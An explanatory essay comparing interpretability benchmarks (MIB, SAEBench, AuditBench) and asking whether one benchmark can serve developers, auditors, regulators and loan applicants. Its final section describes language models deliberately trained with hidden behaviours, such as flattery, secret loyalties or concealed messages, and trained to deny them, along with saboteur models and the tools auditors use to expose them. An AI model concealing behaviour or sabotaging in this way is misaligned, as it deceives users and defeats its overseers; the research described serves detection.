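# Whether a single interpretability benchmark can serve developers, auditors, regulators and affected individuals at once

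## What interpretability benchmarks test, and who reads the results

Interpretability research tries to show how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output. Modern models store what they learn from data as millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell why a model gave an output just by reading them. An interpretability method gives an account a person can use, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most or a diagram of the components that produced the output. Researchers have proposed many methods, and an interpretability benchmark compares them using the same models, tasks and scoring rules.

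Potential readers of the results want different things. A developer wants to fix the model. A safety auditor wants to know whether it does something harmful that its makers never intended, and a regulator wants to know whether the whole system complies with the law. Someone the model has turned down wants to know why, and what they can do about it. A benchmark may therefore rank methods well for one of these readers and badly for another.

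### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark can test either an interpretability method or an explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) distinguishes the method, which extracts an insight into some mechanism of a system, from the explanation, which also communicates that insight to somebody in terms they understand. The paper's example is SHAP, a popular method that gives each input a score for its influence on the output. Plotting the scores and telling the reader how to read the plot turns them into an explanation.

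Every interpretability benchmark needs four parts: models to explain, a task that the explanation should accomplish, a judge that decides whether it did, and a score that turns the verdicts into a number. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that analyze the internals of language models. It has five models and four kinds of problem for them to solve, one of which is to finish a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. In one of its two tracks, a method has to identify the components that the model uses to solve the problem. The judge is software that overwrites the activity of the components the method left out and checks that the model's answers barely change. The scores go on a public leaderboard, and no person reads an explanation at any stage.

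*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent uses the tools to look for the behaviour and writes ten guesses. A second language model checks whether any guess is right, and the score is the share of runs that succeed.

Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important". They prioritise locating a mechanism precisely and confirming that it causes the behaviour, but someone waiting for a loan decision would have different priorities.

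### One refused loan, four explanations

Suppose a bank runs loan applications through a language model and the model refuses one. What counts as an explanation of the refusal depends first on the units the explanation is made of. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call these units "cognitive chunks" and note that the chunks available to a reader depend on the reader's expertise. A clinician can take in "neurological disorder" as one item, where a layperson sees a list of diseases.

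Developers can explain a model's decision in terms of its internal components. A useful explanation might be that a few attention heads (small parts of the network that move information between words) respond to any gap in an employment history as they would to a missed payment. The developer can switch those heads off, see whether the decision changes, and then retrain or edit the model. Explanations of this kind can also refer to circuits, which are connected sets of components, or to the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's activity.

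The auditor works with a description of what the model tends to do, such as mark down applicants who have complained about the bank and deny this when asked. The description covers many applications, but the behaviour may not have affected a particular one. The auditor can report the behaviour without knowing which components cause it.

A regulator needs a statement about the system, meaning the model together with the data, staff and records around it. An example would be that among applicants with equal incomes and debts, refusal rates for men and women differ by less than one percentage point, and that an employee reviews every refusal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) puts policymakers and auditors in one row of its table of audiences and gives both "system-level summaries". Such summaries suit an auditor who checks compliance, but not one looking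 for a behaviour that the model conceals, because averaging can obscure it.

An explanation for a loan applicant is stated in terms of facts about the applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. It describes how the decision depended on outside facts, without describing the model's internal logic. The paper proposes that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and the same explanation can serve different aims. An applicant whose income is £30,000 can try to earn more, while one whose income the bank recorded incorrectly has grounds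 to challenge the decision.

Feature attribution, the other common form of input-based explanation, scores each input feature for its influence on the output, usually with SHAP or LIME. An attribution might show that income counted most against the applicant, that the employment gap came second, and that a long stay at one address helped a little. It would not show how much more income the applicant would have needed.

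All four explanations can be true of the same refusal, and they differ in scope as well as in unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a rejected loan application to illustrate a local explanation, which gives the reasons for one decision. They contrast it with a global explanation, which describes general patterns and suits a search for bias. Calderon and Reichart expect customers to want local explanations. They think regulators would prefer methods that need no access to a model's internals, so that one set of test cases can check any model against a standard.

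Some evidence suggests that readers do sort themselves this way. Calderon and Reichart had a language model classify 2,009 papers on interpretability for text models, published up to mid-2024. Explanations of internal components were about five times as common within natural language processing, where most authors build models, as in other fields, where most authors only use them. They conclude that non-developers care less about a model's insides. But the papers show which methods researchers used, which is not quite the same as what they needed. Calderon and Reichart also note that researchers in other fields favour SHAP and LIME partly because the software is easy to apply. The count covers only people who publish research, so it leaves out affected individuals such as loan applicants.

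### Interpretable to whom?

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without naming a reader. They define interpretability as the degree to which an agent gains, and can use, the information that a system offers. By that definition, interpretability depends on both the system and the reader, so a benchmark that reports one number per method measures interpretability for one particular reader, whether or not its designers noticed.

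"Interpretable to Whom?" sorts readers into six roles and applies them to a loan application. The creators are the lender or the contractor who built the system. The operators are the front-desk staff who enter the application, and the executors are the senior employees who decide how to act on the model's output. The applicant is the decision-subject. Past borrowers whose records were used in training are data-subjects, and the staff of the financial regulator and the ombudsman are examiners. The interests of these groups can conflict. For example, a lender may not want applicants to understand the model too well, in case they learn to game it.

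This scheme classes both auditors and regulators as "examiners", although they needed different units in the loan example. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects more broadly that a role conflates what a person knows with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both be executors, since both make decisions informed by the model's output, but they need different explanations because the doctor knows medicine. Conversely, an auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having a developer's training.

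"Beyond Expertise and Roles" describes people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (practice with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant might know nothing about neural networks but a lot about how lenders treat people from a certain neighbourhood. Needs range from long-term goals, such as trust in the model, through objectives, such as contesting a decision, to immediate tasks. An applicant may share the objective of contesting a decision with a lawyer, a judge or an activist, who each know different things.

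A benchmark can label its readers "developers", "auditors", "regulators" or "affected individuals", but it also needs to specify what they know and what they have to do. Suppose a study finds method A better for developers and method B better for applicants. Applicants may be unable to read A's output, in which case a better presentation might close the gap. Or A's output, however well presented, may not bear on what an applicant has to decide. If the study changes the readers and the task together, researchers cannot tell which explanation is correct.

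### Who can judge an explanation

The choice of judge depends on which quality the benchmark measures. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Comprehensibility is how easily the intended reader can understand it. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and readers are poor judges of faithfulness.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People do better with this system than without it because the highlighted punctuation alerts them to wrong answers, but the highlights don't show how the model reached any of its answers. The paper concludes that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness.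 Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Orgad and colleagues treat understandability and faithfulness as independent, and propose testing faithfulness by intervening on a model's components and checking whether the predicted change follows. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. Sun also argues that no single form of explanation or metric is enough for all tasks, though this is more a reading of the field than a measured result. Even so, a benchmark for all four audiences would need at least to test faithfulness on the model and have readers judge understandability and utility.

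How close those readers and their tasks must come to the real ones is a question of cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Real users perform real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, or a lawyer uses it to decide whether a lender discriminated.
- People, often laypeople, perform simplified tasks. They see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or they say what would have to change for the output to be different.
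- No people take part, and a formal proxy, such as how few features an explanation uses, stands in for its quality.

Proxies take little time or money to use, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people benefit from. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses automatic proxies of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark is harder to place in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme because no person takes part, but the agent is the real user where AI agents do the auditing in practice.

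Experiments with people are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts and must have missed some, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Many of the 128 did not report what their participants knew or did for a living, and many recruited students when the intended users were pilots or doctors. Most methods therefore have no results from tests with people for any of the four audiences.

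One recent approach uses language models in place of human readers. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), a system explains a medical prediction in three versions, each for a different audience, and a language model has to match each unlabeled version to its audience. A correct match shows that the text looks like it was written for that audience, but it doesn't show whether the audience can use it. The study also surveyed people.

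### Three meanings of serving everyone at once

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest picturing a table where each row is a real-world task, each column is a method, and each cell shows how well the method performs on the task. If each audience has its own rows, the idea that one benchmark could serve all four splits into three claims.

1. *The single-ranking claim.* One score puts the methods in order, and the order holds for everyone: if method A scores above method B, then A helps developers, auditors, regulators and affected individuals at least as much as B does. No two rows of the table rank a pair of methods in opposite ways. A single dependable rank reversal, in which A beats B for one audience or task and loses to it for another, is enough to refute the claim for the methods concerned.
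2. *The shared-tests claim.* Every method goes through the same tests on the same models, and the benchmark reports a separate score for each audience. The rows may disagree about which method is best. The claim fails if the tests cannot supply some audience's score, for instance because nobody in them ever has to decide whether to challenge a decision.
3. *The shared-materials claim.* The audiences have only the models and the data in common, and each sets its own tasks, judge and score. The claim fails if materials that suit one audience are useless to another. A model that only completes sentences about who gave what to whom has never refused anybody a loan, and no new scoring rule will turn its outputs into decisions that a person could contest.

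The strongest claim is that one ranking holds for every audience. If it does, a shared set of tests could be used to report it to each of them. A weaker claim is that the audiences can share tests, and the weakest is that they can share models and data, which shared tests already include. A weighted average of separate scores also produces a single ranking, but that ranking depends on the weights.

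Different ratings from different audiences do not by themselves refute the single-ranking claim. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations while playing various stakeholders. The assigned role explained about 71% of the variation in simplicity ratings and about 7% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. For nearly every method, the simulated end user generally gave the lowest ratings, and the simulated developers and data scientists tended to give higher ones. If end users rated every method lower by the same amount, the order of the methods would not change. The gap between simulated readers varied across methods, so the order could reverse for some of them, but only a comparison of methods within each audience can show whether it does. For affected individuals, that comparison requires human raters.

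## Benchmarks of a model's internal parts: MIB and SAEBench

Like MIB, SAEBench uses no human raters. It scores sparse autoencoders, mostly with small classifiers and in one test with a language model as judge. Both benchmarks are meant for people who build or study models. A score that cannot rank methods consistently for one audience is unlikely to do so for four, so these benchmarks are the easiest test of the claim that a single ranking can serve everyone.

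### Circuits and how MIB scores them

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a block called an MLP, which processes the information held at each word. Every component takes in the output of earlier components and adds its own. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that can do a particular task more or less by itself.

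MIB's first track compares methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition on the benchmark and gives a typical item: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model should continue with "Mary". MIB pairs each item with a counterfactual input, which might be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, making "John" the right answer. The test has four steps.

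1. The method gives every component or edge an importance score.
2. The benchmark builds nine circuits from the highest scores. The smallest keeps 0.1% of the model and the largest keeps half.
3. For each circuit, software runs the model on the original sentence but overwrites everything outside the circuit with the values it takes on the counterfactual sentence.
4. The software records *m*, the model's preference for the right answer. This is the raw score, or logit, for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

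If the circuit does the work, the preference for "Mary" should survive the overwriting. Faithfulness, written *f*, expresses how much of it survives:

*f*(C) = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(N) − *m*(∅))

N is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which the software has overwritten every component. Suppose *m* is 4 for the whole model and −4 for the empty circuit, where a positive value means that "Mary" scores higher than "John". A circuit with an *m* of 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components push the output towards the wrong name. A circuit that leaves them out might have an *m* of 8, which gives a faithfulness of 1.5.

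Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and compute two metrics from the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. If method A's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size and method B's had 1.5, B would score better on CPR (1.5 against 0.9) and A would score better on CMD (0.1 against 0.5).

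Real circuits overshoot too. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2, circuits found by a method called MAttr go well past the whole model's preference on the sentences about two names. CPR rewards this overshoot and CMD penalises it. On MIB's public test data, the paper's own circuit finder, JuntaLearner, beats MAttr on CMD. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, the two metrics ranked a pair of methods in opposite orders. On multiple-choice questions for the model Llama 3.1, one entry beat a simpler baseline on CPR, 1.22 to 1.00, but did much worse on CMD, where lower is better, scoring 0.45 against the baseline's 0.09.

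The ranking reverses here within a single audience because the purposes differ. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an unwanted one. A developer who is shrinking a model might reasonably choose method B, while a colleague tracing a fault in the same model would choose method A.

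Other technical choices matter too. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for circuit analysis, warns that rankings can reverse when the overwriting method changes, for instance from using values from a counterfactual input to using average values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object to weighting all circuit sizes evenly. Circuits with 50% to 51% of the components count as much as circuits with 1% to 2%, although almost any method recovers the behaviour with half the components. On one grammar task, CPR and CMD both gave a better score to a method that needed large circuits and then overshot, while a score weighted towards small circuits ranked first the method that recovered the behaviour with fewer components.

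MIB's two scores, CPR and CMD, measure whether a circuit is enough for a task. The developer in the loan example wanted to switch a circuit off, and neither score predicts what would happen then, because the model may be able to do the task without that circuit. GPT-2 has backup attention heads that become active only when someone disables the main ones. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each group separately, the backups appeared to have the larger effect (0.74, against 0.14 for the main heads). They then held later components at their normal values, so that the backups could not compensate, and the main heads had the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60). They propose one score for how much of the behaviour disappears with the circuit, and another that subtracts the damage to other tasks. The bank's developer would need both, since the heads that respond to employment gaps may also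 be useful for other tasks.

### Testing for a causal variable

MIB's second track tests methods for finding a concept inside a model. At each stage of its calculation, a model holds long lists of numbers called activation vectors. A researcher suspects that one of these vectors contains a named quantity, and the method has to find it.

To study addition, for example, the researcher first writes down a causal model of how a sum might work: add the ones digits, carry 1 if they total ten or more, then add the tens digits and the carry. The carry is the causal variable. In 13 + 25 it is 0, and in 17 + 28 it is 1, because 7 + 8 makes 15. If the researcher sets the carry in the first sum to 1 and changes nothing else, the ones digit is still 8, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 1, and the answer is 48.

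The benchmark makes the same change inside the language model. It runs the model on both sums, takes whatever the method identified as the carry from the run on 17 + 28, and inserts it into the run on 13 + 25. An answer of 48 counts as a success. An answer of 38 would mean the insertion had no effect, and 45 would mean it transferred the whole result of 17 + 28, not just the carry. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

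Methods differ in the units they swap. The simplest units are neurons, the individual numbers in the vector, but a concept may be spread over many neurons and one neuron may respond to several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It rewrites the vector *x* as a much longer list *h* in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds *x* from *h*:

*h* = ReLU(W<sub>E</sub>*x* + b<sub>E</sub>)

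*x̂* = W<sub>D</sub>*h* + b<sub>D</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W and b terms are weights that training adjusts. In the basic version, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises the total activity in *h*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of *h* is a feature. Researchers don't choose the features in advance. They look after training for ones that people can name, such as a feature for French text.

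Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a variable the researcher specifies, such as the carry. It rotates the vector into new coordinates, swaps a few of them between two runs, and compares the model's answer with the one the causal model predicts. Training adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. The result is a small set of directions that hold the variable.

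Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best on this track and that SAE features did no better than neurons. The table gives the results that Arad and colleagues report for Llama 3.1, the largest model in the benchmark. Each figure is the percentage of swaps that succeeded, averaged over the model's layers. "Whole vector" means swapping everything, and the last column gives the better of the competition's two entries.

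| Causal variable | Whole vector | Neurons | SAE features | DAS | Best 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53 | 68 | 64 | 75 | 84 |
| Country of a city | 47 | 53 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 47 | 58 | 55 | 63 | 72 |
| Carry in addition | 35 | 47 | 38 | 54 | 53 |
| Position of the right option | 46 | 66 | 58 | 77 | 81 |
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 77 | 86 | 80 | 94 | 95 |

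The columns for neurons and SAE features use the same procedure to choose which entries to swap, so the difference between them comes from the units. Neurons score higher on all six variables. They also do so in a smaller model, Gemma 2, although three of those gaps are only one or two points. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since argued more broadly for neurons as the unit of analysis.

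The comparison that DAS wins is less like-for-like, because DAS is trained on the same kind of swap that the benchmark later uses to test it, and someone has to name the variable beforehand. An auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody has thought of cannot train DAS to find it. SAEs don't need the variable named in advance, which is much of their appeal as auditing tools. MIB's ranking therefore applies to researchers who already have a hypothesis, and MIB does not test how well a method works without one.

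A low score is also hard to interpret. On the carry variable in Gemma 2, swapping the whole vector succeeded 29% of the time, DAS 31% and neurons 33%. The methods may all have failed to find the carry, or Gemma 2 may add without using a separate carry, in which case the researcher's causal model was wrong.

### What the 2025 competition added

Four teams entered ten methods in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which aimed to improve on MIB's baselines. Finding a circuit exactly requires a separate run of the model for every component, so most methods estimate each component's importance from gradients, which indicate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in that component. One team averaged the estimates of several such methods. On the sentences about Mary and John, this raised the best CPR from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen-2.5. Another team discarded edges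 whose importance switched between positive and negative across samples, and did especially well on CMD. CMD could improve only slightly on the Mary and John sentences, because the stronger baselines already scored between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the metric. Even a single method's scores may not describe the same circuits. For GPT-2, the averaging method has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03, but a set of circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the two scores must belong to different circuits.

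The gains on causal variables were larger. One team added non-linear steps to DAS and improved on it by 9 to 12 points for the three facts about cities, though not for the carry. Arad and colleagues caution that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find almost any variable, even ones the model does not contain. If so, part of the improvement may come from the added network learning the variable itself. They want further controls before anyone treats the features as real parts of the model. A developer can run those controls, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard would assume that the highest-scoring method is the most faithful.

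### SAEBench's eight metrics

MIB treats SAEs as one method among several, while *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs with each other. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and scored them on eight metrics in four groups.

- *Reconstruction.* The benchmark replaces the model's activations with the SAE's rebuilt version and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next word survives.
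- *Concept detection.* Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from only one, two or five SAE features. A test for "absorption" looks for holes in a feature. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may fail on an arbitrary few because other features have taken them over.
- *Interpretability.* A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. It then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature, and the accuracy of the predictions is the score.
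- *Disentanglement.* RAVEL changes one fact and checks that related facts stay put, so that Paris moves to Japan but its people still speak French. An unlearning test tries to remove knowledge of biology and nothing else. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) begins with a classifier that has confused profession with gender, deletes a few gender features and measures how far this repairs it. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) deletes the features for one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

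The ranking of SAE designs depended on the metric. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features from coarse to fine, did best on five of the eight metrics but trailed other designs on reconstruction. P-annealing SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on reconstruction. SAEs with fewer active features were often easier for people to interpret but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

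Karvonen and colleagues concluded from these reversals that the metrics "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score". Users have different priorities, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any set of weights would be arbitrary. The users they had in mind were users of SAEs, a much narrower group than the four audiences.

### An audit of the metrics

Reversals between metrics matter only if each metric is reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits the metrics that score an SAE's general quality. Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, tested whether a metric gives the same SAE the same score twice, whether its scores improve as the SAE is trained, whether they match the truth where it is known, and whether they can distinguish one SAE from another.

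For the first check, Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, the gap between two SAEs scored once each has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Because *s* is estimated from five runs, a 95% test requires a gap of about 2.78 × *s*√2, or 3.93*s*. For a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, a gap of 0.008 is enough, on scores of about 0.80. For TPP with 50 features deleted, the gap must be 0.083. The SAE's average TPP score was 0.094, so another SAE would have to score nearly twice as high for a single run of each to show that it was better.

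With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores also fell as the SAEs trained longer, although every reconstruction measure improved. TPP scores rose with training when ten or fewer features were deleted, but fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more were deleted. SCR scores fell for two of the four SAEs even at the standard setting of ten deleted features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin tested the metrics on artificial data built from 16,384 known features. One SAE was perfect by construction, yet SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP at its standard setting had essentially no correlation with true quality. Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well, but nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 99% on the simplest task, so the scores barely separated good SAEs from very good ones. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all. They are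 two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs came first, so that result now rests on the other three, one of which (absorption) the audit did not cover.

Developers usually have to choose between similar SAEs, and the metrics did worst at telling these apart. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random seeds, and recorded 34 scores for them at several points in training. Chanin then split the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the seed and the moment of measurement. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. Pure noise reaches that level less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven scores concern reconstruction, two come from the larger version of sparse probing, and one is part of RAVEL. The interpretability score reached 16%, which Chanin counts as weak evidence. For nine scores,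 the best variant was different for each seed, though chance alone would produce this result for more than a third of the 34 scores.

The interpretability score also doesn't measure what a feature does to the model's output, as a small test in the audit's appendix shows. Chanin shuffled the part of an SAE that writes its features back into the model, so every feature still responded to the same texts but had the wrong effect. The score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle. A label such as "French text" can therefore describe accurately when a feature is active without indicating what the feature does. Even an SAE with random weights scored 0.694.

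Sparse probing also failed to detect the shuffle. RAVEL detected it, falling from 0.70 to 0.29, as did SCR and TPP, which fell to about zero. SCR and TPP, the two metrics Chanin tells people to avoid, can therefore detect a fault that the most dependable metric does not. Anyone who drops them needs another test of what features do. RAVEL is the obvious candidate, though its data in SAEBench covers only one family of models.

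Finally, Chanin compared how different metrics ranked the same SAEs, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed a great deal and 0.08 for the four similar ones.

### Units that the designers chose

Every test in the two suites depends on deciding what an explanation consists of before any method runs. In MIB's second track, the unit of explanation is a causal variable that a researcher has specified. In sparse probing, SCR and TPP, it is a concept that already had labelled data, such as a profession or a sentiment. SAEBench's interpretability test is more open because the language model can describe a feature in any terms, but the test measures only whether the description is intelligible to a language model.

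MIB's circuit track lets a method choose any components but does not require it to explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks score the location of a circuit, while explaining its parts still largely requires human analysis. A method could top the leaderboard by listing several hundred edges without explaining any of them. That list may be a useful start for a developer who plans to edit the model, but an auditor would still have to work out what behaviour the edges produce, and a loan applicant could do nothing with it.

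The second track could, in principle, test for a concept that a loan applicant would recognise. A researcher might write a causal model of a loan decision in which income and existing debts determine whether the loan is affordable, and affordability determines the answer. Swapping the bank model's internal value for affordability between two applications would then test whether the model decides on that basis. The testing method would carry over from addition to loans fairly easily, but new materials would be needed because none of MIB's tasks involves a decision about a person. From a good result, the applicant would learn only that affordability mattered inside the model, not how much more income would have been enough.

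### The defence that these suites are for researchers

One objection is that nobody offered MIB or SAEBench to regulators or loan applicants, so it is unfair to fault them for neglecting those groups. This is largely right for SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues address researchers who develop SAEs and practitioners who choose between them. They refuse to publish a combined score, partly because users differ, and they say their numbers may miss what researchers learn from studying features by hand.

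This is partly true of MIB. Mueller and colleagues chose their priorities with researchers in mind, but researchers and developers do not all want the same thing from a circuit, as the reversals between CPR and CMD show. The scores are also used beyond their intended audience. *CircuitKIT* lists engineers who want a safety audit based on a model's actual mechanism among its users, and it gives them the same kind of faithfulness score. The scores may suit such an audit, but MIB does not test whether they do.

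So this reply answers the charge that the designers overclaimed, but anyone who makes it also concedes the point about a shared benchmark. If the suites were never meant for other audiences, their rankings cannot be used as evidence of what would help those audiences.

### What disagreement between metrics means for a shared score

The correlation of 0.08 could come from noise as easily as from different users needing different rankings. If two metrics are each close to guessing, their rankings will not match, whatever they measure. The audit suggests that noise explains a good part of the figure. Reconstruction error ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order for every training seed. SCR's order at its standard setting changed from seed to seed, so it could hardly agree with other metrics. Each comparison also involved only four SAEs, so any correlation between two rankings is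 very coarse.

The figure of 0.44 is better evidence of real differences in what the metrics measure, because those SAEs were far enough apart for several metrics to separate them clearly. The metrics tended to agree, with exceptions such as the Matryoshka design. SAEBench's own reversals also suggest that the metrics measure different things, and they involve many more SAEs.

More datasets and repeated runs reduce noise in benchmark scores. The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, for example, is much steadier than the original with five. But repetition can't remove real disagreement between metrics, such as a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and readable features. Averaging the two would give a stable score, but a developer who wanted one property could end up with an SAE chosen for the other.

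A score built from these metrics for all four audiences would have both problems. Its ranking of similar methods would depend heavily on the random seed, which would mislead every audience equally, and its ranking of very different methods would depend on whose priorities set the weights. Developers would find some of their priorities among the metrics, and auditors might find a few, but regulators and loan applicants would have no metric of their own to weight. The closest metric to a regulator's concern is SCR, which deals with gender bias in a classifier that predicts people's professions. But the researchers biased that classifier on purpose, and it is separate from the language model and makes no decisions about anyone. SCR is also one of the two metrics that failed the audit.

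## A benchmark for safety auditing: AuditBench

Most tests in MIB and SAEBench target something a researcher has already named. A safety auditor often starts with only a suspicion that a model may do something harmful, but has to finish with a claim that somebody else can check. "The model is too positive" would be hard to check, but a colleague could check "The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and ordinary feedback to everyone else" by sending one message as an Anthropic researcher and one as someone else, then comparing the feedback.

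One of the 14 behaviours planted in AuditBench's models is favouring researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The benchmark's unit of explanation is a behaviour described in a sentence or so, which is close to what an auditor would put in a report.

### How the benchmark works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to show one behaviour each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain settings. For example, one model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when its task appears to be generating synthetic data. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) with weaker or stronger training against confessing to it.

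The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one tool, from one of three groups:

- *Black-box tools* use only the target's inputs and outputs. The agent can write the first words of the target's reply (prefilling), make the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue a piece of raw text outside any chat (text completion). In a fourth set-up, the agent reads records of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, has already held with the target.
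- *Scaffolded black-box tools* do the first three of these in bulk. A helper model invents 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.
- *White-box tools* read or change the target's activations. One lists active SAE features. Another, the logit lens, shows which words the model is leaning towards partway through its layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Steering, which comes in two versions, adds a direction to the activations to push the target towards honesty or towards confessing.

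The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, or very roughly 19,000 words, then makes its ten guesses. Each set-up gets 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 runs in total.

A run succeeds if any of the guesses is right, which rewards making many different guesses. Every model the agent faces has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a tool leads to a benign model being flagged. An auditor whose report could delay a release would also want to know that. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a smaller exercise in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two benign ones.

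The figures below come from the current version of the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a fault in the training data had taught many of the harder targets in the original version to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The agent's success rate with chat alone is now 35.5%, compared with about 37% in their March 2026 summary.

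### Which tools helped

The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raises the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. The next best are scaffolded user sampling at 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling at 51.6%. All three work without access to the model's internals, but they need more than a public chat interface, because prefilling and text completion require control over how the prompt is formatted. An outside auditor without that control would get something close to the chat-only result.

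White-box tools helped on some targets and did harm on others. The table compares the average of the five white-box set-ups with chat alone.

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | White-box average compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point apart |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
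| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

Whether chat alone or a typical white-box tool does better therefore depends on the kind of target, even with the same auditor and scoring. On a benchmark made only of models in the top row, white-box tools would have looked like the better choice. Nobody knows which row is most like a future model that hides something of its own accord, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of target.

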